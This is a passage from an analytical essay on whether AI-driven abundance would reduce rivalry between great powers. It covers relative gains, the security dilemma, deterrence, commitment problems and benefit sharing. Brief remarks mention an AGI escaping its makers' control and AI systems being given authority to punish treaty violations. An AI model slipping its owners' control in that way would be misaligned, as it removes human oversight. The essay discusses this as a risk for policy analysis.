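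Lieshout adds that states are most sensitive to gaps when they are close to each other in power, since even a small gain by a near-equal may be a threat. A far stronger state can worry less about them, and a far weaker one avoids a quarrel. This complicates Forethought's proposal, because a deal would create the largest surplus when rivals have even odds, and if Lieshout is right, those rivals would also most resent each other's share of it.

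He suggests, more hopefully, that as successful institutions lead states to specialise and rely on one another, each has more to lose from a breakdown and pays more attention to its own payoff. But Hassabis's version of abundance works partly by ending dependence, since a country with cheap fusion and desalination needs less from its neighbours. Abundance might lower k if it came from trade, but if it let each country supply itself, it would remove one of the reasons for k to fall.

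The satiable goals that seemed to repair Drexler's argument face another difficulty, because satiation calms a state only if it applies to the state's dislike of a rival's gains as well as to its material needs. If a finite amount of resources can meet those needs, each further unit is eventually worth almost nothing to the state. Unless its dislike of a rival's gains fades just as quickly, that dislike will account for a growing share of its remaining motivation. Keynes similarly expected people's relative needs to outlast their absolute ones.

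The second table of risks shows how much such a shift could matter. A state with k = 0.5 that expects tenfold growth should accept up to a 55% risk of failure. If k rose to 0.9 when the state expected thousandfold growth, it should accept up to a 75% risk, which would make the richer future more dangerous.

### States that would rather gamble

Forethought's surplus comes entirely from risk aversion. A government that valued every unit equally would value a race at even odds at 5,000.5 units, slightly more than an even split, and would have no reason to sign a deal. A deal would still make sense if the race did damage. If it destroyed a fifth of the total, the race would be worth about 4,000 units to each side, and a deal would save them about 2,000 in total. But at k = 1 that saving is worthless too, because neither side expects the damage to change its relative position.

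Lieshout, citing the political scientist Robert Jervis, writes that states generally avoid risks when they stand to gain and take them when they stand to lose. Whether a state takes risks therefore depends largely on what it counts as a loss. In Forethought's model, each power holds 10 units today, so 5,000 would be an enormous gain, and both should want to secure it. But a government that already thinks of first place as its own may see the same 5,000 as losing half of what it is due.

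Governments sometimes judge an offer against what they hoped to get. In a 1993 agreement, China and India reaffirmed the existing line on their disputed border. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* counts this as a relative loss for India, which gave up no ground it held but got less than it wanted. If two AI powers both entered negotiations expecting to win, each could see an even split as a similar loss, and both might prefer to race.

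### Holding the parties to a deal

Even a deal that both sides want at the outset faces the commitment problem, because sanctions and a damaged reputation are no threat to a state that is about to dominate everyone else. Forethought considers several ways to hold the parties to the deal.

One option is for the two powers to grow at the same pace, each ready to retaliate if the other takes more than its share. This can work if each can see what the other is doing, no single violation could be decisive, and both care enough about future cooperation. Forethought compares it to nuclear arms control. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences so that each superpower remained vulnerable to the other, which made a first strike less attractive. The weakness of this approach is that one side might secretly build the means to break away.

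Growing in step with a rival suits a state that worries about its position, because the ratio between them never changes. But the threat of retaliation that enforces this arrangement may not deter such a state from breaking it. A state with k = 1 gets nothing from equal growth, so it has no fear of losing it. Retaliation would restrain that state only if it left the state behind its rival.

The two powers could also make a temporary agreement, such as one covering the resources they expect to use in the next 20 years. The signatories of the 1959 Antarctic Treaty provided for a review after 30 years, partly because they did not know what the continent's resources would be worth. A short agreement is easier to sign, but whoever is stronger when it expires will dictate the next one, so both sides may race to be stronger by then.

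Forethought's other proposals rely on AI itself. Each power could authorise AI systems to punish violations, even if its own leaders later preferred not to. The Soviet Union's "Dead Hand", designed to order a nuclear strike even if the leadership had died, was a crude version of this idea. An AI system could fit its response to the size of the offence, though the other side would still have to verify that the system would do what its owner promised. Each power could also install systems that would damage its own side if it broke the terms.

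More ambitiously, the two powers could build a joint military force controlled by AI systems bound to uphold the treaty, or gradually merge some of their functions, as European Union members did with trade policy and, in some cases, currency. A human-run world police strong enough to restrain great powers would be worth capturing, but Forethought thinks jointly designed AI systems might in principle be tamper-proof. It is more hopeful than not that some mix of these methods could work, but admits that officials may find them too strange and untested to rely on.

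A joint force could restrain even a state with k = 1, because it would make a grab fail whether or not either side wanted to grow rich. But the two powers would have to build it before either was strong enough to do without it.

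## Security: why wealth may not satisfy the demand for relative power

Realists think states care about a rival's gains mainly out of fear, since no court or police force above them can keep the peace. Abundance would not obviously reduce this fear, because the rival would become rich too.

### Survival without a world government

Kenneth Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979) is the best-known statement of the realist case. In *Reckless States and Realism*, fellow realist John Mearsheimer traces the theory to two assumptions: states live under no higher authority, and they want above all to survive. Waltz deduced from these that states will care a great deal about the balance of power and try to be somewhat stronger than their potential rivals. This advantage improves a state's chances of survival but does not guarantee it.

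Neither assumption depends on states being poor. Waltz wrote that insecure states must ask who will gain more from a deal, and that even the prospect of large gains for both will not lead them to cooperate while each fears how the other will use its new capabilities. Grieco based his formula on the same fear. If they are right, thousandfold growth would matter to each state mainly because its rivals would have a thousand times the means to arm.

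But if two rival states want only to be safe from attack, both can succeed, provided that neither needs superiority to feel safe. They can't both succeed if each insists on being stronger than the other, however rich they become. Much therefore depends on whether a state can protect itself without threatening its rival.

### The security dilemma

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) describes the security dilemma, in which one state's steps to protect itself make others less safe. A householder can put bars on the windows without alarming anyone except burglars, but states have fewer options of this kind and so often face this dilemma.

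Before the First World War, Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could seize Germany's colonies and cut off its trade. When Germany built a powerful fleet, the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, told the king that German naval superiority would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas no British victory at sea would bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis thinks the British were right that Germany built its navy against them, but that they often overlooked how threatening their own navy looked to Germany.

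AI could make it harder for states to tell defensive measures from threats, or either from ordinary economic growth. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe discuss this problem in the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). Software that manages supply chains can also coordinate swarms of attack drones, and inspectors would struggle to check which it was doing without learning military and commercial secrets. A government watching its rival build data centres can't easily know how much of the computing power is for economic use and how much is for war.

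Some of Jervis's argument better supports the hope that abundance would help. He thinks the dilemma comes mainly from the harm a state suffers if it cooperates and its rival does not. A resilient state can risk waiting to see what a rival does, just as well-fed hunters can risk trusting their companions. A very rich state might be resilient, with stockpiles, spare factories and the ability to rebuild quickly. It would also have less need to control supplies abroad in case war cut them off, a motive that Jervis thinks partly explains Japan's drive into China and Southeast Asia before the Second World War.

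He also observes that the dilemma weakens when a government has urgent needs at home, because buying arms then means leaving some of those needs unmet. Abundance would remove that restraint. A state can also become so strong that it no longer fears anyone, which lets it exploit others safely and gives them a reason to arm. Wealth therefore reduces the security dilemma only if it makes states hard to conquer without making them better able to attack.

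### When a rival can use its gains

Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, traced concern about relative gains to the constraints states face, whereas most scholars in the debate had traced their disagreement to what states want. The states in his model care only about their own welfare, but one may be able to use force against the other. If an advantage would let a state gain more from fighting than it loses, its rival has to worry about relative gains, and cooperation can collapse. Both states can ignore relative gains if the losses from fighting would be too great for either to benefit.

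*'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* notes that the debate borrowed its methods from how economists study firms. Economists assume that a monopolist and a firm with many competitors both want profit, and that they behave differently because their markets differ.

To illustrate with numbers that are not Powell's, suppose A and B each have 100 units of output, and a deal would raise A to 110 and B to 150. B could then attack, and the winner would take whatever the war had not destroyed. If each side's chance of winning is proportional to the square of its output, an economic lead brings a larger military one. B would win 65% of the time.

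If the war destroyed 5% of the 260 units, B could expect about 161 units from attacking, more than its 150. A could expect only 86, less than the 100 it started with. A should therefore refuse the deal, though it has no objection to B's wealth as such. If the war destroyed 20% of the total, B could expect only 135 from attacking, so it would not attack, and A could safely accept its 110. B gains from attacking only if the war would destroy less than about 11% of the total.

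Suppose the deal would instead give A 110,000 units and B 150,000. The dividing line is still 11%, because B's temptation to attack depends on the ratio between the two economies and on the share that war destroys. The extra wealth makes the deal more attractive to A, but it doesn't make A any safer afterwards. If war destroys little, A still has a 35% chance of winning everything, and that chance is now worth about 86,000 units. An A that cared only about its average wealth would sign the deal even though it expected an attack, while an A that put survival first would refuse.

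In Powell's model, how much two powers racing to build AGI would lose by using force matters more than the size of their economies. Autonomous weapons might reduce those losses by sparing soldiers' lives, and a reliable way to disarm a nuclear rival would reduce them much further. If neither development reduced them, the United States and China would have little security reason to fear each other's growth.

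### Two powers or many

Duncan Snidal argued in 1991 that concern about relative gains is a serious obstacle to cooperation between two states but weakens as the number of states grows. Two states that cooperate may gain unequally, but both pull ahead of the states that stay out.

Suppose a deal gives A 10 units and B 20, and A compares its own gain with the average gain of all other states. If B is the only other state, A falls 10 behind. If there is a third state, C, which gains nothing, A falls 10 behind B but moves 10 ahead of C, so it breaks even on average. If two more states also gain nothing, A ends up 5 ahead of the average. Having other states around also makes it riskier for A to refuse, because B can take its offer to C.

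*Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases* (Mosher 2003) argues that Snidal's result depends on two unstated and inaccurate assumptions. A separate problem is that the simple average in the example gives a weak, friendly state such as Belgium as much weight as a dangerous rival, even though pulling ahead of Belgium would do little to reassure the American government about China.

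Snidal's result gives almost no reason for optimism about a race between two powers, because each compares itself mainly with the other. A state's worry about any one rival would weaken only if more states became serious contenders. A race with five leaders might therefore produce less concern about relative gains than a race with two, although an agreement among five would probably be harder to negotiate and police.

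### An arms bill that grows with the economy

Even if the gains from abundance were large and equal, the states might spend much of them on arms. Suppose A and B contest a prize worth V. They buy arms costing a and b, and each side's chance of winning is its share of all the arms, so A's expected payoff is:

V × a ÷ (a + b) − a

An extra unit of arms raises A's chance of winning by b ÷ (a + b)². A should keep buying until V times this amount falls to 1, the cost of a unit. If the two states are equal, a = b and the condition becomes V ÷ 4a = 1, so each spends V/4.

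When the prize is 100, each side spends 25 and has an even chance of winning, so its expected payoff is 25. If one side alone cut its spending to 15, its chance of winning would fall to 37.5% and its expected payoff to 22.5. If both disarmed, each could expect 50, but either could then do better by buying a few weapons.

When the prize is 100,000, each side spends 25,000 on arms, a thousand times as much as before, and the odds are still even. Each state also ends up a thousand times better off, but the contest uses up half of the prize, just as it did when both states were poor.

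Arms spending may keep rising with wealth even if the most important prize, freedom from domination by the other side, does not grow with the economy, because buying weapons is less of a sacrifice for a richer state. Let W be the fixed value of winning and a be each state's arms spending. Each state then arms until W ÷ 4a equals the value of the last unit it keeps for other purposes. The table shows how much two equal states that each spend 5% of their output on arms today would spend as they grew richer.

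| Output compared with today | Every unit valued equally | Logarithmic value (θ = 1) | Value with a ceiling (θ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 times | 0.5% | 5% | 28% |
| 100 times | 0.05% | 5% | 66% |
| 1,000 times | 0.005% | 5% | 87% |

With the logarithmic utility that Drexler uses, the share of output spent on arms never changes, so a thousandfold economy supports a thousandfold army. If material wants have a ceiling, that share rises steeply. At a thousand times today's output, each state would spend 87% of it on arms and still have about 130 times as much for everything else as it has now. Satiable wants make the arms race worse, although they seemed to repair Drexler's argument about dividing wealth. People who already have nearly everything they want give up very little when their government buys another weapon.

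These results depend on the strong assumptions that only the ratio between the two sides' arms affects the odds of winning, that defenders have no advantage, and that one side's victory is the other's defeat. They also depend on the states being unable to agree to limit their forces, although both would benefit.

Rivals would spend even more if the higher spender always won. Two equal rivals would then, on average, together spend as much as the prize is worth. But fighting may damage what the attacker wants. *Asymmetric All-Pay Auctions with Spillovers* (2021) models an invasion in which the attacker's effort ruins part of the territory, which strengthens the defender's position. The effect could be large if the prize were a rival's chip factories and laboratories.

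James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, describes another way in which arming can lead to more arming. *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (2018) models two states that repeatedly choose how much to arm and whether to attack. When state A arms to deter state B, peace becomes less valuable to A because it has to keep paying for the weapons. War then becomes relatively more tempting to A, so B needs more arms to deter it. In the usual account of the security dilemma, states arm because they are unsure of each other's aims, but Fearon's model does not require that uncertainty. Abundance would weaken this loop if military spending shrank as a share of output, and would leave it largely intact if spending grew as fast as output.

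### Security that both sides can have

One side must lose the arms contest, but Jervis argues that states can be safe together when defending is easier than attacking. Randall Schweller, a realist who thinks states compete largely over goods they cannot share, concedes that all states can have security at once.

Suppose defence is easier than attack, and a state feels safe with a third of its rival's forces. If A and B each have 100 units of arms, both have far more than they need and can safely make cuts. Now suppose attack is easier, and a state feels safe only with 1.2 times its rival's forces. A raises its 100 to 120, B responds with 144, and A then needs about 173. The ratio each state needs to feel safe determines whether arms rise or fall. Wealth affects only how long states can afford an arms race, so abundance is worrying when attack is easier and much less worrying when defence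 is.

The evidence that ease of conquest matters is mostly historical. In *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, Van Evera (1998) argues that war is far more likely when conquest is easy. But easier conquest may not always leave states worse off. In *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, Bressler, Trager and Dafoe (2024) find that states do best when defence has a large advantage, because a small force is enough to deter attack. They do worst when attack has a moderate advantage, because keeping the peace requires expensive forces and the wars that still break out are large. When attack has a very large advantage, war is likely but tends to be shorter and cheaper.

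Drexler goes further than Jervis. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, he claims that defensive systems could protect a weaker state however unequal the two sides' resources, but he doesn't argue for this and says it needs more investigation. In his example of a grab, A ends up with 90% of the total and B with 10%. Under a traditional military rule, an attacker needs about three times the defender's strength at the point of attack. That advantage would not save B if both states committed all their resources, because A has nine times as much. B would need either a defensive advantage greater than nine to one or some means of protection that does not depend on matching A's resources.

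### What happens when both sides invest far more

The arms contest rested on the assumption that multiplying both sides' forces leaves the odds unchanged. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) question this assumption in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* and find it built into some standard definitions of the balance between attack and defence. They treat economic growth as one way technology can change that balance, so their argument applies directly to abundance.

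In their model of an invasion, a defender spreads its army evenly along a border and an attacker concentrates on a few points. Only so many troops can fight usefully at one point, and the attacker needs a local advantage to break through. Suppose the border has ten points, the required advantage is two to one, and one unit is the most troops that a point can hold. If each side has 1 unit, 0.8 units of the attacking force get through. If each has 2 or 3, the figure rises to 1.2. At 4 units each it falls back to 0.8, and at 5 nothing gets through, because the defender then has enough troops at every point to stop the largest force that fits there.

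When both sides' forces grow, the attacker benefits first and the defender later. A wall that covers half of a border is far less than half as useful as one that covers all of it. Garfinkel and Dafoe give the example of France's Maginot Line, which did not extend along the Belgian frontier, partly because of the cost. They think it plausible that France would have done better in 1940 if both sides had spent twice as much.

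They find the same pattern in cyberattacks that exploit unknown software flaws. Suppose a system has ten such flaws, and the two sides search separately with equal effort. When each side finds one, the attacker has, on average, 0.9 flaws that the defender has missed. That number rises to 2.5 when each finds five, then falls to 0.9 when each finds nine and to zero when each finds all ten. Automated searching could help states find a much larger share of the flaws. It would favour defence decisively only if defenders found most of their flaws faster than programmers introduced new ones.

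Missile defence is less promising. If each attacking missile faces one interceptor with an 80% chance of hitting it, on average two out of ten missiles get through, and 2,000 out of 10,000, so there are more explosions as both sides spend more. A defender could escape this only by filling the air with interceptors, which would get in one another's way. Garfinkel and Dafoe are far from certain, but they think enough drones might eventually protect a target, because drones can hover, coordinate and take on several attackers in turn.

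Abundance might therefore make states secure even if they still care about relative power. Two very rich states might be able to guard every stretch of border and repair nearly every flaw. But growth could favour attackers before it favours defenders, and some threats may always favour attackers. Defenders would also have to spend the money. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) argues that companies at the frontier of cyberdefence are willing to pay for it, but that any defender that invests nothing will lose to an attacker that invests something. A rich state may have many hospitals, power stations and small firms that invest nothing in defence.

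Biological weapons are another worry. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage over defenders in biosecurity and that AI may increase it. The report also warns that research into AI defences can speed up attacks, sometimes in unpredictable ways. Garfinkel and Dafoe draw no firm conclusion about peace, partly because scholars still disagree about how much an advantage for attackers contributes to war.

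### A nuclear deterrent can be enough

Nuclear weapons may already provide the protection that Drexler's weaker state needs. A government that can be sure of destroying its enemy's cities even after the worst possible attack gains little from more warheads. A secure deterrent therefore seems to be enough for a state that wants only to avoid conquest.

In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Fearon argues that AGI will not change this. He gives the example of North Korea, whose population is less than half of South Korea's, 7% of America's and 2% of China's, and whose economy is tiny beside any of theirs. Before nuclear weapons, such a country would have been almost helpless against a determined great power unless it was allied with another. Now North Korea's arsenal makes it quite secure against invasion, and the United States, despite having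 thousands more warheads, has not been able to coerce the Kim regime into giving up its own.

Fearon argues that even if AGI made one country enormously rich, that country could not use its wealth to conquer a nuclear-armed rival. To do so, it would need either a first strike that disarmed the rival completely or a nearly perfect defence against retaliation, and he considers both unlikely.

A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and hidden stores of weapons at nearly the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could test the whole operation in advance. Fearon doubts that even a superintelligent system could give a trustworthy estimate of the strike's chances, because the necessary information would not exist. The defender could make the task harder with decoys, random movements and command systems kept off any network.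 If AI made submarines easy to find at sea, the great powers could put their missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where no foreign navy could hunt them.

A perfect shield against nuclear weapons faces similar problems. Hypersonic missiles can change course unpredictably, and a state could instead smuggle a bomb into a port or hide one there in advance. Fearon points out that smugglers already bring huge volumes of drugs past determined border forces. He concedes that an AI able to control the minds of foreign leaders and officers would defeat these methods, but he thinks nuclear weapons would hardly be the main problem in such a world.

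How much deterrence a state needs still depends partly on its rival. If a state wants 20 warheads to survive an attack and one in ten would survive, it needs 200. If the rival's sensors improved so that only one in a hundred would survive, the state would need 2,000, or a better way to hide the ones it has. Fearon expects states to respond successfully to such changes, but he accepts that doing so could be costly and dangerous. A state can therefore have enough deterrence at any given time, but new technology can raise the amount it needs.

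A secure deterrent also does not end every military contest. Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to wrestling, in which the stronger side can throw the weaker one. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more about the issue can win even if it is poorer. States can still fight over limited prizes such as Taiwan or Kashmir. *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* examines such conventional wars, which might escalate by accident into a full nuclear exchange. A richer state could have an advantage in the fighting itself, which may be enough to make its rival care about relative gains.

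Countries without nuclear weapons get no such protection. Fearon thinks that the first states to exploit AGI on the battlefield might seize territory from them, as Azerbaijan did in Nagorno-Karabakh partly by using drones early and well. He guesses that once several states have AGI, it will help defenders more than attackers, because attackers have to cross open ground under better surveillance and more accurate fire. Until then, a non-nuclear state with a fast-growing neighbour has good reason to care about relative power.

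For the United States and China, though, Fearon's argument removes much of the realist objection. By Powell's reasoning, each should worry less about the other's growth because the other could not use it for conquest. But their safety would come from nuclear weapons, which they already have, and abundance would add little to it. If they still compete fiercely, either they want something besides safety from invasion or they trust their deterrents less than Fearon does.

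### Fear of a breakthrough

In the chapter after Fearon's, RAND researcher Karl Mueller argues that what leaders believe about AGI will matter more for stability than how fast it arrives or what it can do. Advocates have predicted that AGI could bring irresistible offensive power, invulnerability to nuclear attack, explosive growth and the ability to manipulate a rival's politics. A government that believed even part of this might see a rival's lead as a threat to its survival and consider attacking before the lead became decisive.

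Mueller does not think such fears usually end in war. Leaders would also have to decide that going to war was a good idea, and they tend to avoid risks they know to be large. Deterrence has mostly worked, particularly between great powers, because the consequences of failure are so obvious. He is more worried about sabotage, cyberattacks and other small or deniable actions, which may look safe and then escalate.

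He advises the leading country not to exaggerate what AGI will do for its military power. This is hard for the United States, because AI companies are much louder on the subject than the government and need to excite investors. Promises of radical abundance could add to the problem. A general in another country may take a speech about thousandfold growth as an estimate of the enemy's future budget, even if the speaker meant it as an offer to share the wealth.

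Governments could try to reassure each other, but Mueller points out that reassurance can conflict with protection. A country might leave its data centres open to attack so that its rival could punish any abuse of a lead. It would then remain vulnerable, and the rival would have to believe that the threat of punishment was real. Spare capacity and better ways to trace a cyberattack avoid this conflict because they make a country safer without giving it much new power to harm others.

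Fearon takes reassurance from the fact that a state can't test a disarming strike, which gives it good reason not to attempt one. But its rival can't test whether the strike would fail, and so may remain afraid. Russia's response to American missile defence suggests how this may work. Fearon reports that worries about those defences, and about the American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, seem to have contributed to Russia's development of Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that no missile shield could stop. The United States has never had a shield that could stop a full Russian attack, but Russia was apparently worried that it might build one.

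## Uneven growth and the shift of power before plenty is shared

AI is unlikely to make every state rich at the same time. The first country to build AGI might grow much faster than its rivals for several years, and it could spend the gains on weapons before sharing any of them. Hassabis expects about a decade of turbulence on the way to abundance. During that decade, relative position could matter more than it does today, because a state that fell far enough behind would have no way to insist on its share.

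The leader could promise to share later. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an online essay, argues that other countries would find a reliable promise far more attractive than the risk of nuclear war. But they would have to believe it, and no earlier treaty could bind a leader that had gained a decisive strategic advantage. According to the essay, a country that alone developed artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly every mental task, would more likely than not gain such an advantage.

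### Why a promise to share can fail

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon asked why rational governments ever fight, since war destroys things they could have divided. One of his answers is the commitment problem, which can lead to war even if both governments know exactly how strong each side is and would rather avoid the losses from fighting.

Suppose states A and B divide 100 units of output a year, and a war would permanently cut that to 80. Today each has an even chance of winning. B is about to build AGI, which will raise its chance to 90% from next year on.

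1. If A attacks now, it has an even chance of winning the 80 units that survive the war, so it can expect 40 a year.
2. From next year, B could expect 72 a year from a war, so it will not settle for less in peace. That leaves A with at most 28.
3. B can compensate A this year, but only out of the 100 units that exist.
4. The best offer A can believe is therefore 100 units this year and 28 a year afterwards. Over six years that comes to 240 units, the same as A expects from war. Over any longer period, war pays A more.

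B would be willing to promise A 45 units a year forever, which would leave both better off than a war. But A knows that from next year B could get at least 72 by breaking the promise.

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) attributes such failures to large, rapid shifts in power. In a case like this one, if governments care enough about the future, A will attack when the rise in B's chance of winning, multiplied by the fraction of output that survives a war, is greater than the fraction the war destroys. Here 0.4 × 0.8 is 0.32, which is greater than 0.2. B's best offer would be enough to prevent war only if war destroyed at least about 29% of output. A slower shift would also help, because if B's chance of winning took 20 years to reach 90%, B would have 20 years to compensate A instead of one.

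In this example, A attacks even though it doesn't expect B to invade. Fearon writes that a declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival has grown stronger. In his interpretation of the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq was not going to invade the United States, but controlling more oil would have given it leverage over the oil-dependent American economy. In 1914, German leaders worried about what a stronger Russia would do in the Balkans. Fearon thinks this worry made them more willing to risk a war, though he doubts that it caused one by itself. With AI, a nuclear deterrent might keep B's army out of A's territory, but it would not make B share its wealth.

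### What a thousandfold total changes

If output were a thousand times larger both before and after the shift in power, A would face the same choice at a larger scale. But AGI would produce the growth and the shift together, so the effect of abundance depends on what a war would do to the growth.

Suppose a war now would prevent anyone from building AGI. A can expect 40 units a year from fighting. If A waits, total output rises to 100,000 units a year, of which 80,000 would survive a later war. A would have a 10% chance of winning that war, so even if B concedes as little as possible, A can get 8,000 a year by bargaining. A should clearly wait. If it cares only about wealth, it should wait even if its later chance of winning would be as low as one in 2,000.

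This supports the hope about abundance. A very large total can overcome the commitment problem if a war would forfeit the growth and the weaker state keeps some ability to resist. If B's advantage were complete, A would have to rely on B's generosity, although B would need to give only 0.04% of its output to leave A as well off as if it had fought. Bostrom and colleagues hoped for more than that, but a government that valued its independence might refuse to depend on a gift of any size.

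Now suppose that the winner of a war today could go on to build AGI itself. Fighting now gives A an average of 40,000 units a year once the growth arrives, against at most 28,000 if it waits. Waiting therefore loses A at least 12,000 units a year, and B has only this year's 100 units to offer in return. Abundance makes the problem worse here because B, the rising state, would have to compensate A for not attacking before B became rich.

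### How long an early lead might last

All of this assumes that B's lead would last. Rivals have usually copied new technologies and caught up. Sytsma's RAND study *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) models when that would not happen with AGI.

The model has two blocs, a leader and a follower. It tracks the gaps between them in AI quality, how widely their economies use AI, hardware, and other capital. These gaps can widen one another. Better AI spreads faster, wider use produces lessons that improve the AI, and the extra income pays for more hardware. Imitation and saturated markets tend to narrow the gaps.

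When hardware is plentiful and AI progress does not speed up further progress, the lead grows if the product of the two feedbacks between quality and use exceeds the product of the rates at which the two gaps would otherwise close. In one of Sytsma's illustrations, both feedbacks are 0.9 and both gaps would close at a rate of 0.2 a year. The lead grows because the product of the feedbacks, 0.81, is far more than the product of the closing rates, 0.04. In another, AI progress has stalled, the feedbacks are 0.05 and 0.1, and both closing rates are 0.25. The lead fades because 0.005 is less than 0.0625.

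Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each, with head starts of three months to two years. The blocs converged in only 20% to 24% of runs, and the leader's income reached a hundred times the follower's in 39% to 62%, depending on the length of the head start and the speed of investment. In the rest, the gap was still modest after 20 years, with the leader about 30% richer on average, but it was on course to widen. A longer head start hardly changed how often the blocs converged, but it made extreme gaps more common.

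These percentages depend on the ranges from which Sytsma drew the inputs, so they are not probabilities. The most important input is whether a lead in AI quality makes further progress faster. It ranges from −0.30 to 0.50, and any positive value means that it does. Sytsma therefore assumes an "intelligence explosion" of some strength in about five eighths of the runs. The table shows these runs separately, and the percentages in its second row are estimated from the width of the input's range.

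| | AI progress feeds on itself | It does not |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that reached a hundredfold gap | 1,942 | 82 |
| Approximate share of all runs of that kind | 78% | 5% |
| Hundredfold gaps avoided by strong controls on the leader's technology and hardware | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Hundredfold gaps avoided by strong limits on the leader's foreign markets | 0.8% | 19.3% |

In the last two rows, the follower stepped in after the leader had become five times as rich. If progress sped up further progress, even strong measures usually failed. They worked better when the follower acted sooner, which gives a worried government a reason to act before it knows how large the danger is.

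The follower can prosper despite a hundredfold gap in output. If both blocs start level and the follower grows by 3% a year, it will be about 80% richer after 20 years. But the leader could match the follower's entire output with 1% of its own. It could double the follower's income or build an overwhelming army, and its own people would give up little.

Sytsma does not say which it would do, or whether economic dominance would turn into military dominance. The model also leaves out alliances and assumes that AGI can replace human labour completely and that its owners can control it.

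*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), written by Jacob Stokes for the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance. A country would still have to use it for valuable tasks at a lower cost than the alternatives, which might sometimes be unworkable. For example, an AI could design an excellent missile that the country lacks the factories to build. Stokes expects AGI to affect the balance of power through growth, influence over information, new military capabilities, loss of control and domestic politics. Loss of control could leave the country that built AGI weaker than before.

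Stokes describes the report as informed speculation, so it cannot show that Sytsma's extreme outcomes are unlikely. But it offers a reason to think that military power would lag behind the technology, which would give rivals time to respond or bargain. Stokes doubts that the winner would dominate, but still does not think it safe to let a rival win. CNAS advises the United States to rehearse when and how it might stop China from developing AGI, and to prepare to steal the technology if China gets it first.

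### Sharing benefits and sharing power

A leader that wanted to share, out of generosity or to prevent an attack, would have to decide what to give. People who work on AI governance distinguish sharing benefits, which makes the recipient better off without much changing the balance of power, from sharing power, which changes that balance. The distinction is blurry, as some possible gifts from B to A show.

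| What B shares | Could A use it to become stronger? | Could B take it back? |
|---|---|---|
| The recipe for a medicine | Only a little | No |
| Cash | Yes | It could stop future payments |
| Monitored use of an AI model on B's computers | Somewhat, though B could block military uses | Yes, at once |
| A copy of the model | Yes | No |
| Data centres in A's territory | Yes | Only by force, or by withholding parts and repairs |

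Cash from B can help A arm itself, even if B insists that A spend it on hospitals. Suppose A already spends 20 units on hospitals and 5 on arms. If B gives it 20 units for hospitals, A can move its own 20 to arms and still meet B's condition. It would then spend 25 on arms, five times as much as before. A free medicine has the same effect on a smaller scale, because it saves money that A can spend elsewhere.

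GovAI's *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* discusses a proposed "AI Growth Bond", which would buy shares in AI companies and pay dividends to other countries. The recipients would have a claim on future growth, but the companies' home government could stop the payments. Sharing the resources needed to build AI would give other countries more independence, but GovAI warns that it would also spread technology with military uses and might slow progress at the frontier. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* combines redistribution and technology transfer with rules against spreading dangerous capabilities, to limit the danger.

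The gifts that are safest for B to give do little to protect A. Monitored access to a model could transform A's economy, but B could switch it off during a dispute. B could not take back a medicine, but the medicine would give A no way to enforce B's other promises. To solve the commitment problem, B would have to give A something that reduced B's ability to break the deal.

States have sometimes done this. In classical European diplomacy, as Fearon notes, a power that gained territory was expected to let others make matching gains, which gave them less reason to attack it. Computing capacity might play a similar role today. But the giver then has to worry about how the recipient will use its new strength. In 1939, Stalin seems to have wanted some small Finnish islands to defend Leningrad. Finland refused to cede them, largely because the Finns feared that he would use them to press for more,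 and the Soviet Union invaded.

Powell, drawing on a later model of Fearon's, shows that such concessions need not end in war if each one changes the balance of power only slightly. The danger comes when a single concession shifts the balance sharply, as the loss of a mountain pass might. B could therefore hand over data centres a few at a time and watch how A behaved, but handing over a copy of its best model would be more likely to cause a sudden shift.

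Any large economic gain that B shared would probably add to A's military strength. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) notes that Waltz warned against separating economic matters too sharply from military ones, since states use each to serve the other. AI may blur the line further. In a Chatham House paper on defence investment and the AI race, Bego (2026) lists the blurring of civil and military technology among the trends reshaping the competition.

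But a gain can be large for A and still too small to threaten B. If B has 100 units and A has 1, a gift of one unit doubles A's income and still leaves B almost 50 times as rich. The gift would not endanger B even if A spent all of it on weapons. Sharing is least risky for B once it is far ahead, but by then A can no longer force it to share.

This suggests that B should make its promises early. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use a decisive advantage against them. The paper concludes that this would be hard if they were already sure that it would gain such an advantage and use it against them. If they were uncertain, which the paper considers more realistic, reassurance might be enough to keep them from starting a preventive war. Forethought's bargaining model also gave a reason to act early, because the surplus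 from a deal shrinks as it becomes clear who will win.

### Whether the danger favours restraint

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the prospect of a decisive lead is a better reason for restraint than for conflict. It accepts, for the sake of argument, what advocates of a race assume, that ASI would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states are rational and put survival first. If so, a rival that saw ASI coming might attack to prevent it. An AI able to defeat a great power's army would also threaten its makers if they lost control of it, and whoever controlled it could overpower the government and citizens at home.

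They conclude that states are in a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back as long as the other does too. In their illustration, each state gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

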